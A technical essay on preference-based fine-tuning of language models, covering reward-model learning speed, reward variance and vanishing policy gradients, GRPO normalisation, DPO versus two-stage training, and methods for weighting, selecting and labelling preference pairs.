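A reward model usually gives a linear score, $w\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the embedding of the prompt with the whole answer and the single vector $w$ replaces the unembedding matrix. With frozen embeddings, training it is the same logistic fit as in the yes/no task. If $w$ starts at zero and $\bar z$ is the mean embedding of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, the average score difference after one step is

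$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\bar z\|^2 .$$

The squared separation appears again, and this time the formula also covers long answers, because the score has no softmax denominators.

However, $\bar z$ compares answers, whereas Im and Li's separation compares prompts, so a behaviour can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose the embedding of a persona statement followed by "Yes" or "No" were the sum of a statement vector and an answer vector. With equal numbers of fitting and non-fitting statements, $\bar z$ would be zero however far apart the two groups of statements were. Any $w$ would favour the same answer for every statement and order only half the pairs correctly. To do better, the model has to represent whether the answer suits the statement. We therefore can't infer from the separations of 5.09 and 18.26 on Llama-3.1-8B how fast a reward model would learn those behaviours.

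For long answers, the separation argument fits reward models better than it fits DPO. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training a reward model on one pair changes its scores for other answers through dot products between embeddings. The change in DPO's implicit reward also depends on the particular tokens, which can reverse its direction. DPO may therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one but shares few of its words.

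### Small reward variance means a small gradient

In the second stage, the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. Policy-gradient methods then raise the probability of answers that score above average. For one prompt with expected score $V$, and leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the gradient is

$$\nabla V=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

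If nearly all the answers the policy is likely to write have similar scores, $r-V$ is close to zero for most of them, and the exceptions are too rare to contribute much. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turn this into a bound. For rewards between −1 and 1 and answers of $L$ tokens,

$$\|\nabla V\|\;\le\;6LJ\,s^{2/3},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's own answers and $J$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The bound does not depend on $V$, so the gradient can vanish even when the policy's answers are poor.

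The contributions of different tokens to $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ are uncorrelated, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound, $\|\nabla V\|\le\sqrt L\,J\,s$. For $L=200$ tokens and $s=0.01$, this bound is $0.14J$, compared with $56J$ from the original theorem.

Even with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, prompts with little variation in score contribute almost nothing compared with the others, because the optimiser rescales the gradient of the batch as a whole. The 2023 paper proves a similar bound for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

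To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5 models with PPO on seven text-generation datasets. Three of these had many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation in reward. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of its change in reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

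Poor exploration could explain this result, so they also trained small classifiers for which they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with low initial variation, while supervised training succeeded quickly. In a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning takes time at least of order $1/s^2$, while supervised training takes only order $\log(1/s)$.

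A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning was the most effective remedy. It raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not help. Supervised training on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, achieved 96% of the reward obtained after the full supervised phase. The experiments used small models, and none used rewards learned from human preferences.

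### Two equally accurate reward models

Reward variance, the square of $s$, depends on both the reward model and the policy, while a reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-\tfrac13$. Proving this requires showing that a small gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

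Suppose a policy gives a good answer, A, and a mediocre answer, B, about half the time each, and writes gibberish, C, once in 10,000 attempts. Two reward models use the same range of scores, and both correctly rank A above B and B above C.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A / B / C | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 / 0.98 / −1 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
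| A's optimal probability at $\beta=0.1$ | 99.995% | 55% |

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and with a separate parameter for each answer, training on the narrow model's scores takes about 50 times as long to raise A's probability to 90%. With the penalty at $\beta=0.1$, A's probability never reaches 90%. Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 50 would restore the gap between A and B, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

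The difference between the two models has no effect if they are only used to choose answers. In best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, both models make the same choice. They also give DPO the same labels, so DPO training would be identical with either model.

The example also shows a weakness of reward variance as a measure. About 80% of the narrow model's variance comes from the gibberish, which means much of it is unrelated to choosing between A and B.

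Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using a strong public reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. After normalising the scale of all the models' rewards, they ran policy gradient with each one.

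Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with some of the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models was a better training signal than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of reward variance and overall accuracy was 0.94.

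These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy from 59% to 66%, so their effects can't be separated using those five alone. The compressed reward is better evidence because it changes the spread of the scores but keeps their order. High variance also has a drawback when the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores but, because of its low accuracy, not the largest gain in true reward.

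### How separation reaches the policy

A behaviour's separation can affect the policy through the score gaps that the reward model learns. For example, suppose the perpendicular behaviours A and B have separations of 4 and 1 in the reward model's embeddings. Stopping reward-model training at time 1 leaves score gaps of 2.66 for A and 0.44 for B. If the policy starts at 50% on the preferred answer for both, its initial learning speed on each behaviour is proportional to the score gap, so it initially learns A six times as fast as B. Training the reward model until time 10 reduces this ratio to 2.3.

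The policy's starting probabilities can reverse the order. If it gives A's preferred answer a probability of only 1%, the speeds are proportional to $0.01\times0.99\times2.66\approx0.026$ for A and $0.25\times0.44=0.11$ for B. The policy then initially learns B about four times as fast as A, although B is less separated. Im and Li's expectation is therefore plausible for behaviours that the policy already shows about equally often, but separation alone does not predict the order for other behaviours.

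One could test this directly with the persona data by training a single reward model on several behaviours, recording the separation and score gap for each, and then tracking each behaviour during reinforcement learning.

### Normalising scores within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}} .$$

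The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two answers, the advantages depend only on the sign of the score difference.

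Normalisation therefore removes much of the difference between the wide and narrow reward models. In any group that contains only A and B, the two models produce identical advantages. Score gaps of 2.66 and 0.44 between behaviours in separate prompts also lead to updates of the same size, so a better-separated behaviour no longer benefits from its larger gap. But if the gap of 0.02 between A and B were an error in the reward model, normalisation would magnify it too. One outlier can also undo the effect. With a single gibberish answer in a group of 16, the narrow model's advantages for A and B differ by only 0.04, compared with 2 in an evenly split group without gibberish.

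Normalisation helps much less when good answers are rare. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy is correct with probability $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation weights each prompt by an extra $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This would shrink the 2,500-fold difference between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.0001$ to 50-fold. With groups of 16, however, the difference is still about 1,250-fold, because 99.8% of the groups for the harder prompt contain no correct answer. When every answer in a group has the same score, the formula for the advantages divides zero by zero. The policy learns nothing from such groups, whether their advantages are set to zero, as in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, or the groups are left out of the analysis, as in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*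 (2026).

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO may have little practical effect. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO. Without that division or the normalisation for length, it reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two random seeds. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and maths answers are easier to check than human preferences.

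Within a single prompt, a behaviour whose scores vary widely can still dominate the advantage. If the total score is the sum of two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 4 and 1, the advantage has a correlation of 0.97 with the first and 0.24 with the second. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

*GDPO* (2026) also normalises rewards separately, because normalising their sum loses information. In a group of two answers, one that beats the other on one of two yes/no rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on both. Separate normalisation distinguishes these cases, but it requires a score for each behaviour. A single reward model trained on mixed preferences gives only a total, so the developer cannot normalise each behaviour's score separately.

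### When the models are imperfect

The optima are also shared only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best distribution over answers. Shi and colleagues prove what happens with unlimited data when one or both conditions fail. They measure performance by expected true reward minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

| Which model is adequate | Two-stage training compared with DPO |
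|---|---|
| Both | Equally good |
| Reward model only | At least as good, and sometimes better |
| Policy only | At most as good, and sometimes worse |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

The three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO made the best answer less likely, belongs in the second row. When a policy cannot fit every preference, DPO tends to lose behaviours that seldom appear in the comparisons, while reinforcement learning loses those that add least to the total reward. A behaviour with a small score gap is therefore at risk under reinforcement learning even if it appears often. Shi and colleagues prove that drawing new pairs during training does not always close DPO's performance gap in this case.

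DPO also has difficulty with limited data because it has to adjust the probability of each token according to how good the likely continuations are, whereas a reward model only needs to score the finished answer. A reward that depends on a few features can therefore require a policy update that depends on many.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a two-token task with $d$ features, of which $k$ affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is at most of order $(k\log d)/n$ for a reward model that exploits this sparsity, and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. They cite a measurement in which $k/d$ was between 4.2% and 7.5%. For $d=4096$, and ignoring constants, DPO's bound would be only about 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's.

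That result uses an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which generally takes a lot of computation. The practical alternative has a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, where the practical estimator's bound is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem does not prove that the practical estimator has an advantage.

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model suggest the advantage may exist anyway. Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, labelled for either overall quality or safety. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. They did not break the results down by behaviour, so the experiments do not show whether the reward model's advantage was greatest on preferences that are hard to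 tell apart.

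## Choosing and weighting pairs

When an important behaviour is hard to distinguish, a developer can give it more weight, change the loss or ask annotators for more information. The best choice depends on how far the behaviour lags and which other behaviours are in the dataset. In the frozen-embedding theory, a developer can determine both before training.

### Measuring before training

For each behaviour, a developer runs the positive and negative prompts through the starting model and computes $b_i$, the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings. Dot products between these vectors give the separations, angles and priority levels. The table shows this calculation for three invented behaviours and omits the common factor $\beta^2\eta/4$ from the gains.

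| Behaviour | $b_i$ | Separation | Angle from A | Gain on the first step | Priority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 0° | 5.33 | 0.80 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 63° | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 135° | −0.33 | −0.05 |

The angles show that the first step makes C worse, because C points away from A, and B contributes too little to offset A's effect. From separation alone, we would expect C to improve slowly.

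Sampling error makes weak behaviours look better separated than they are. Embeddings on Llama-3.1-8B typically lie about 41 from their group's mean, so two groups of 50 statements with identical true means would still appear about 8 apart. With 500 statements per group, they would appear about 2.6 apart. To correct for this, one can compute $b_i$ on each half of the statements and take the dot product of the results, which on average equals the true squared separation.

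Measurements from one model apply only to that model. If the difference vectors are perpendicular, "desire to remove safety precautions" needs 13 times the weight of "willingness to make acausal trades" to gain as much on the first step on Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio is 7 on the instruction-tuned version and 10 on Llama-3.2-3B. Fine-tuning also moves the embeddings, so the measurements may need to be repeated during a long run.

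In their learning-dynamics paper, Im and Li call for shaping the distribution of examples so that DPO's priorities match human ones, but they leave the method to future work.

### What extra weight does

Let $w_j$ be behaviour $j$'s share of the total weight, which increases with the number of pairs it has and with the factor by which the loss multiplies them. On the first step, behaviour $i$ gains $\sum_j w_j\,b_j\cdot b_i$, up to the same common factor. The next table shows what happens when C gets more weight than A and B.

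| Weight on C relative to A and B | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.83 |

C stops getting worse at a weight of 1.5. At a weight of 4, C gains more than A. A's gain has by then fallen to an eighth of its original value, although its share of the weight has only halved. With AdamW, the first step would be the same in all three rows, because both coordinates of the total update stay positive. In thousands of dimensions some signs would change, but weights calculated for plain gradient descent would still be unreliable for AdamW.

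For two behaviours with separations $s_A>s_B$, the gains on the first step are equal when

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A}=\frac{s_A^2-b_A\cdot b_B}{s_B^2-b_A\cdot b_B}.$$

With the separations of 18.26 and 5.09 on Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio is about 5 at an angle of 120 degrees, 13 at 90 degrees and 32 at 80 degrees. Below about 74 degrees, no weighting makes the gains equal. Even training on B alone would then raise A's margins more than B's, because A's two groups lie further apart along B's direction than B's groups do.

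Equalising the gains also slows A more than it speeds up B. In the perpendicular case, a 13-to-1 weighting raises B's share of the weight from 50% to 93%, so B learns only 1.9 times as fast as before, while A learns 6.9 times more slowly. A developer who wants B to reach a useful margin must also train for longer or raise the learning rate. Repeating the same few statements adds weight but no information about new ones, so collecting more statements is better where possible.

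### Minimising the worst group's loss

Weights can also adapt during training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_gL_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.

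At each step, the algorithm draws a pair from one group and multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the pair's loss, adjusted for the size of the group. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight. Groups that accumulate more loss therefore get more weight.

In the idealised case with perpendicular behaviours of separation 4 and 1, keeping the two losses equal requires weights in the ratio 1 to 16. The algorithm can find such weights without measuring any embeddings, but if the groups start with equal weights and the step size for the weights is 0.01, it takes at least 400 steps to reach that ratio. A short fine-tuning run may end before then.

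Ramesh and colleagues prove that the problem has an equilibrium when training changes only the last layer and the reference policy is uniform. The loss is then convex in the model's parameters and linear in the group weights. On separable data, the result also needs a limit on the size of the parameters, since otherwise no finite parameters minimise the loss. In experiments on opinion data, where the groups were populations with different preferences, the method improved performance on the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that topics or tasks could also serve as groups.

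The main risk is that a high loss can have causes other than weak separation. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair in a group, the group's expected loss cannot fall below 0.61, while the loss for a group with unanimous labels can approach zero. The worst-group objective would keep giving the disputed group extra weight even after the model had learned all it could from it. Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the average and the worst case.

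### The order of the pairs

The frozen-embedding theory gives little reason to expect that a curriculum, which presents easy pairs before hard ones, will help much. If behaviours are perpendicular and the learning rate is constant, each behaviour's margin depends only on how much training it has received, not on when. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first half of training contributes three quarters of the total step size, so hard pairs presented in the second half receive only a quarter.

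Gao and colleagues sorted pairs from easy to hard, using each pair's loss under models that had not trained on it. Across four models and two datasets, training in this order beat training on the full dataset in random order, but training on only the easy pairs in random order worked about as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out hard pairs. Performance fell when training reached the hard pairs, and neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch prevented this.

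Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, also found that an easy-to-hard order beats a random one. Their method, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs but changes the loss. It first applies DPO to pairs whose quality ratings differ by at least 0.5, and then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in the remaining pairs. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the imitation loss is

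$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w^{(t)}\mid x,\,y_w^{(<t)}\big).$$

This loss ignores the rejected answer, so it avoids the direct push that can lower the likelihood of both answers under DPO. In UltraFeedback, the threshold selected 7,387 hard pairs out of about 61,000. MixDPO outperformed DPO and several variants on three benchmarks. This shows that the preferred answers in hard pairs can be useful training text, although imitating them does not use the comparison with the rejected answers. Imitating the same number of preferred answers from easy pairs would help show whether those from hard pairs are especially useful.

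### Dropping hard pairs or keeping only them

Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, discards the hard pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite, training only on the hardest tenth. The three studies define difficulty as follows.

| What makes a pair hard | Treatment of hard pairs | Reported result |
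|---|---|---|
| High loss under copies of the model trained on the other half of the data | Drop the hardest half | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rises from 15.1% to 27.1% on Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% on Llama-3-8B |
| Small or negative reward margin under a separate, already aligned model | Train only on the hardest 10% | Win rate is 0.9 to 1.3 points above that of a random 10% on four datasets |
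| Small difference in quality ratings | Switch from DPO to imitation | Better than DPO on three benchmarks |

The win rates in the first two rows come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for answer length. The first two definitions are almost the same, because the DPO loss falls as the reward margin rises. Sorting pairs by either gives the same order if the margins come from the same model. Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep those with the smallest.

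Qi and colleagues justify selecting pairs with small margins by arguing that these pairs have larger gradient weights. This argument is inconclusive because the weight depends on the margin in the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start, while the margins they use for selection come from another model. They also treat a margin of zero as the most informative, but their rule ranks negative margins even higher, so it can favour pairs with wrong labels.

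Their experiments are better evidence. They trained reward models on the selected tenth of each dataset and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer comparisons. On its harder chat comparisons, these models were always more accurate than models trained on a random tenth, and in three of four cases they were more accurate than models trained on the full dataset. With the Skywork dataset, for example, accuracy was 78% with the selected pairs, 69% with the full dataset and 64% with a random tenth. This supports the view that small-margin pairs carry information about subtle differences. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 84% with the full Skywork dataset to 61% with the selected tenth, but a random tenth reached only 63%, so most of that loss comes from using less data.

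Qi and colleagues report that their method beats Selective DPO on all four datasets, but they restrict both methods to 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback, and found that keeping too few pairs limits training to the simplest examples and hurts performance. The comparison therefore shows which method selects the better 10%, but doesn't test whether to drop the hardest half of the data.

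Gao and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from controlled runs in which they tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the selected data. Hard examples still lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. In separate experiments, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so a pair that is too hard for one model may be useful to a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model also benefited slightly less from a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty rankings than from its own.

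None of this shows that dropping hard pairs is safe for a particular behaviour. In the earlier example with an equal mix of the two Llama-3.1-8B personas, one epoch brought the margins to about 0.57 for statements about acausal trades and 0.05 for statements about safety precautions. Keeping only the easier half would remove every statement about safety precautions, while keeping only the lowest-margin tenth would remove every statement about acausal trades. The average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 could still rise even if the model never learned the dropped behaviour. Before filtering, a developer should check how many pairs each important behaviour would lose.

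Choosing pairs by their ratings gives yet another selection. In the earlier examples, MixDPO would classify the pair of drug doses as easy if their ratings differed widely, even though such similar answers could cause displacement under DPO. It would classify two equally good poems as hard. Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from pairs with small rating gaps to displacement, but their measure captures preference strength, not response similarity.

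When labels are noisy, weakly separated behaviours are the first to lose accuracy. Im and Li's 2025 theory suggests that these behaviours need more samples, and filtering leaves them with fewer. If such a behaviour matters, it is better to check its labels or collect more of them than to filter it out.

### Choosing pairs before labelling them

Developers can also choose pairs before anyone labels them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a problem of experimental design. The developer generates more than two answers to each prompt and selects a limited number of informative pairs to label. Eight answers, for example, give 28 possible pairs. The paper derives upper and lower bounds for DPO's performance and uses them to build a computable score for selecting pairs. This could direct more of the labelling budget to a neglected behaviour, if the score gives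 weight to that behaviour.

Research on robots and simulated control tasks shows why informative pairs can be hard to label. In an experiment with human annotators, *DAPPER* (2025) found that people called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. *CLARIFY* (2025) selects clearer comparisons and reports the best results in most of its simulated tasks. Selecting for clarity reduces label noise, but it may not make a behaviour faster to learn, because behaviours that people can easily tell apart may still be weakly separated in a model's embeddings.

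### Betas and targets that vary by pair

A loss can also treat each pair differently:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_i\Delta_i-\gamma_i),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected answer, and $\gamma_i$ is a target margin. Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair and a target of zero.

A higher target raises a pair's starting weight from one half to $\sigma(\gamma_i)$, which is always below 1, so it can at most double the pair's influence on the first step. It cannot offset a 13-fold gap at the start. It matters more later, when it keeps the weight higher on pairs that have not reached their targets.

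A larger $\beta_i$ can offset the gap, but it also reduces the final change in the log-ratio. With perpendicular behaviours, a 13 times larger $\beta$ would give the less separated one the same initial growth in $\Delta_i$. At convergence, the optimal change in the log-ratio is the log-odds of the preference divided by $\beta_i$, so for a preference of 75%, that behaviour would end up with a thirteenth of the change it would otherwise get. Weighting the pair's loss instead avoids this reduction if the model can fit each pair separately.

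*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RDPO, which sets the target from the rating gap, the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected one's. The target is $\gamma_i=(\beta/\beta_1)\times\text{gap}_i$, where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The ratings come from an evaluator, not from the embeddings of the model being trained, so a weakly separated behaviour can still get a high target. MAPPO, one of the methods the paper compares with RDPO, instead multiplies the rejected answer's $\beta$ by the rating gap.

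Let $E_{\text{rat}}$ be the mean squared error of the rating gaps and $E_{\text{DPO}}$ the usual error term for DPO, which shrinks with the number of pairs but grows exponentially with the reward range. With the right $\beta_1$, RDPO's shortfall in regularised reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C\,\min(E_{\text{DPO}},E_{\text{rat}})},$$

where $C$ measures coverage. Accurate ratings therefore improve the bound, and poor ones do no harm as long as the developer knows how far to trust them. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two answers' ratings in up to 30% of pairs, performance hardly changed at $\beta_1=1/10$ but fell quickly at $\beta_1=1/40$.

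Their other method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)+\frac{(\text{gap}_i-\beta\Delta_i)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the rating gaps around the true reward differences. Its bound replaces a factor of $e^RR^2$ with $R^2+V$ when the latter is smaller, where $R$ is the maximum reward. At $R=4$ and $V=1$, this cuts the number of pairs needed for the same bound by a factor of about 51, ignoring constants and logarithms.

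That proof assumes that preference labels and ratings are independent once the pair is fixed. In UltraFeedback, the training dataset, the preferred answer is the one with the higher rating, so the label adds no independent information. At the chosen $V=1/100$, a pair with a rating gap of 1 gets over 99% of its initial gradient from the squared error, so here the method works almost entirely by fitting the ratings.

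In tests with three language models on two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six cases and came second or third in the others. Some of its advantage over DPO may come from weaker regularisation. If the ratings match the true rewards, setting $\beta_1=\beta=0.1$ counts the reward twice and gives the same optimum as DPO with $\beta=0.05$, but the tests ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings, and it still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

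### Asking which comparison is easier

People often find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings. A 2024 workshop paper, *Comparing Comparisons*, proposes a simpler question, the distinguishability query. The annotator sees two pairs, says which is easier to compare and then gives a preference for that pair only.

If ease reflects the difference in reward, the answer indicates how strong a preference is. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and finds that comparison easier than C versus D. The learner can infer that the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, whichever of those two is better. An ordinary comparison would show only that A beats B. The paper reports that the method is easier for annotators and shows potential for faster learning from less data, based on reinforcement-learning benchmarks in which people compare sequences of actions.

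The method has two drawbacks for subtle but important behaviours. Annotators never say which answer they prefer in the harder pair, so these behaviours may get fewer direct labels. How easy a pair is to judge can also depend on the annotator's knowledge or the length of the answers. Someone without medical training may find it easier to choose between two poems than between doses of 5 mg and 50 mg, and the learner would then underestimate how much the choice of dose matters.
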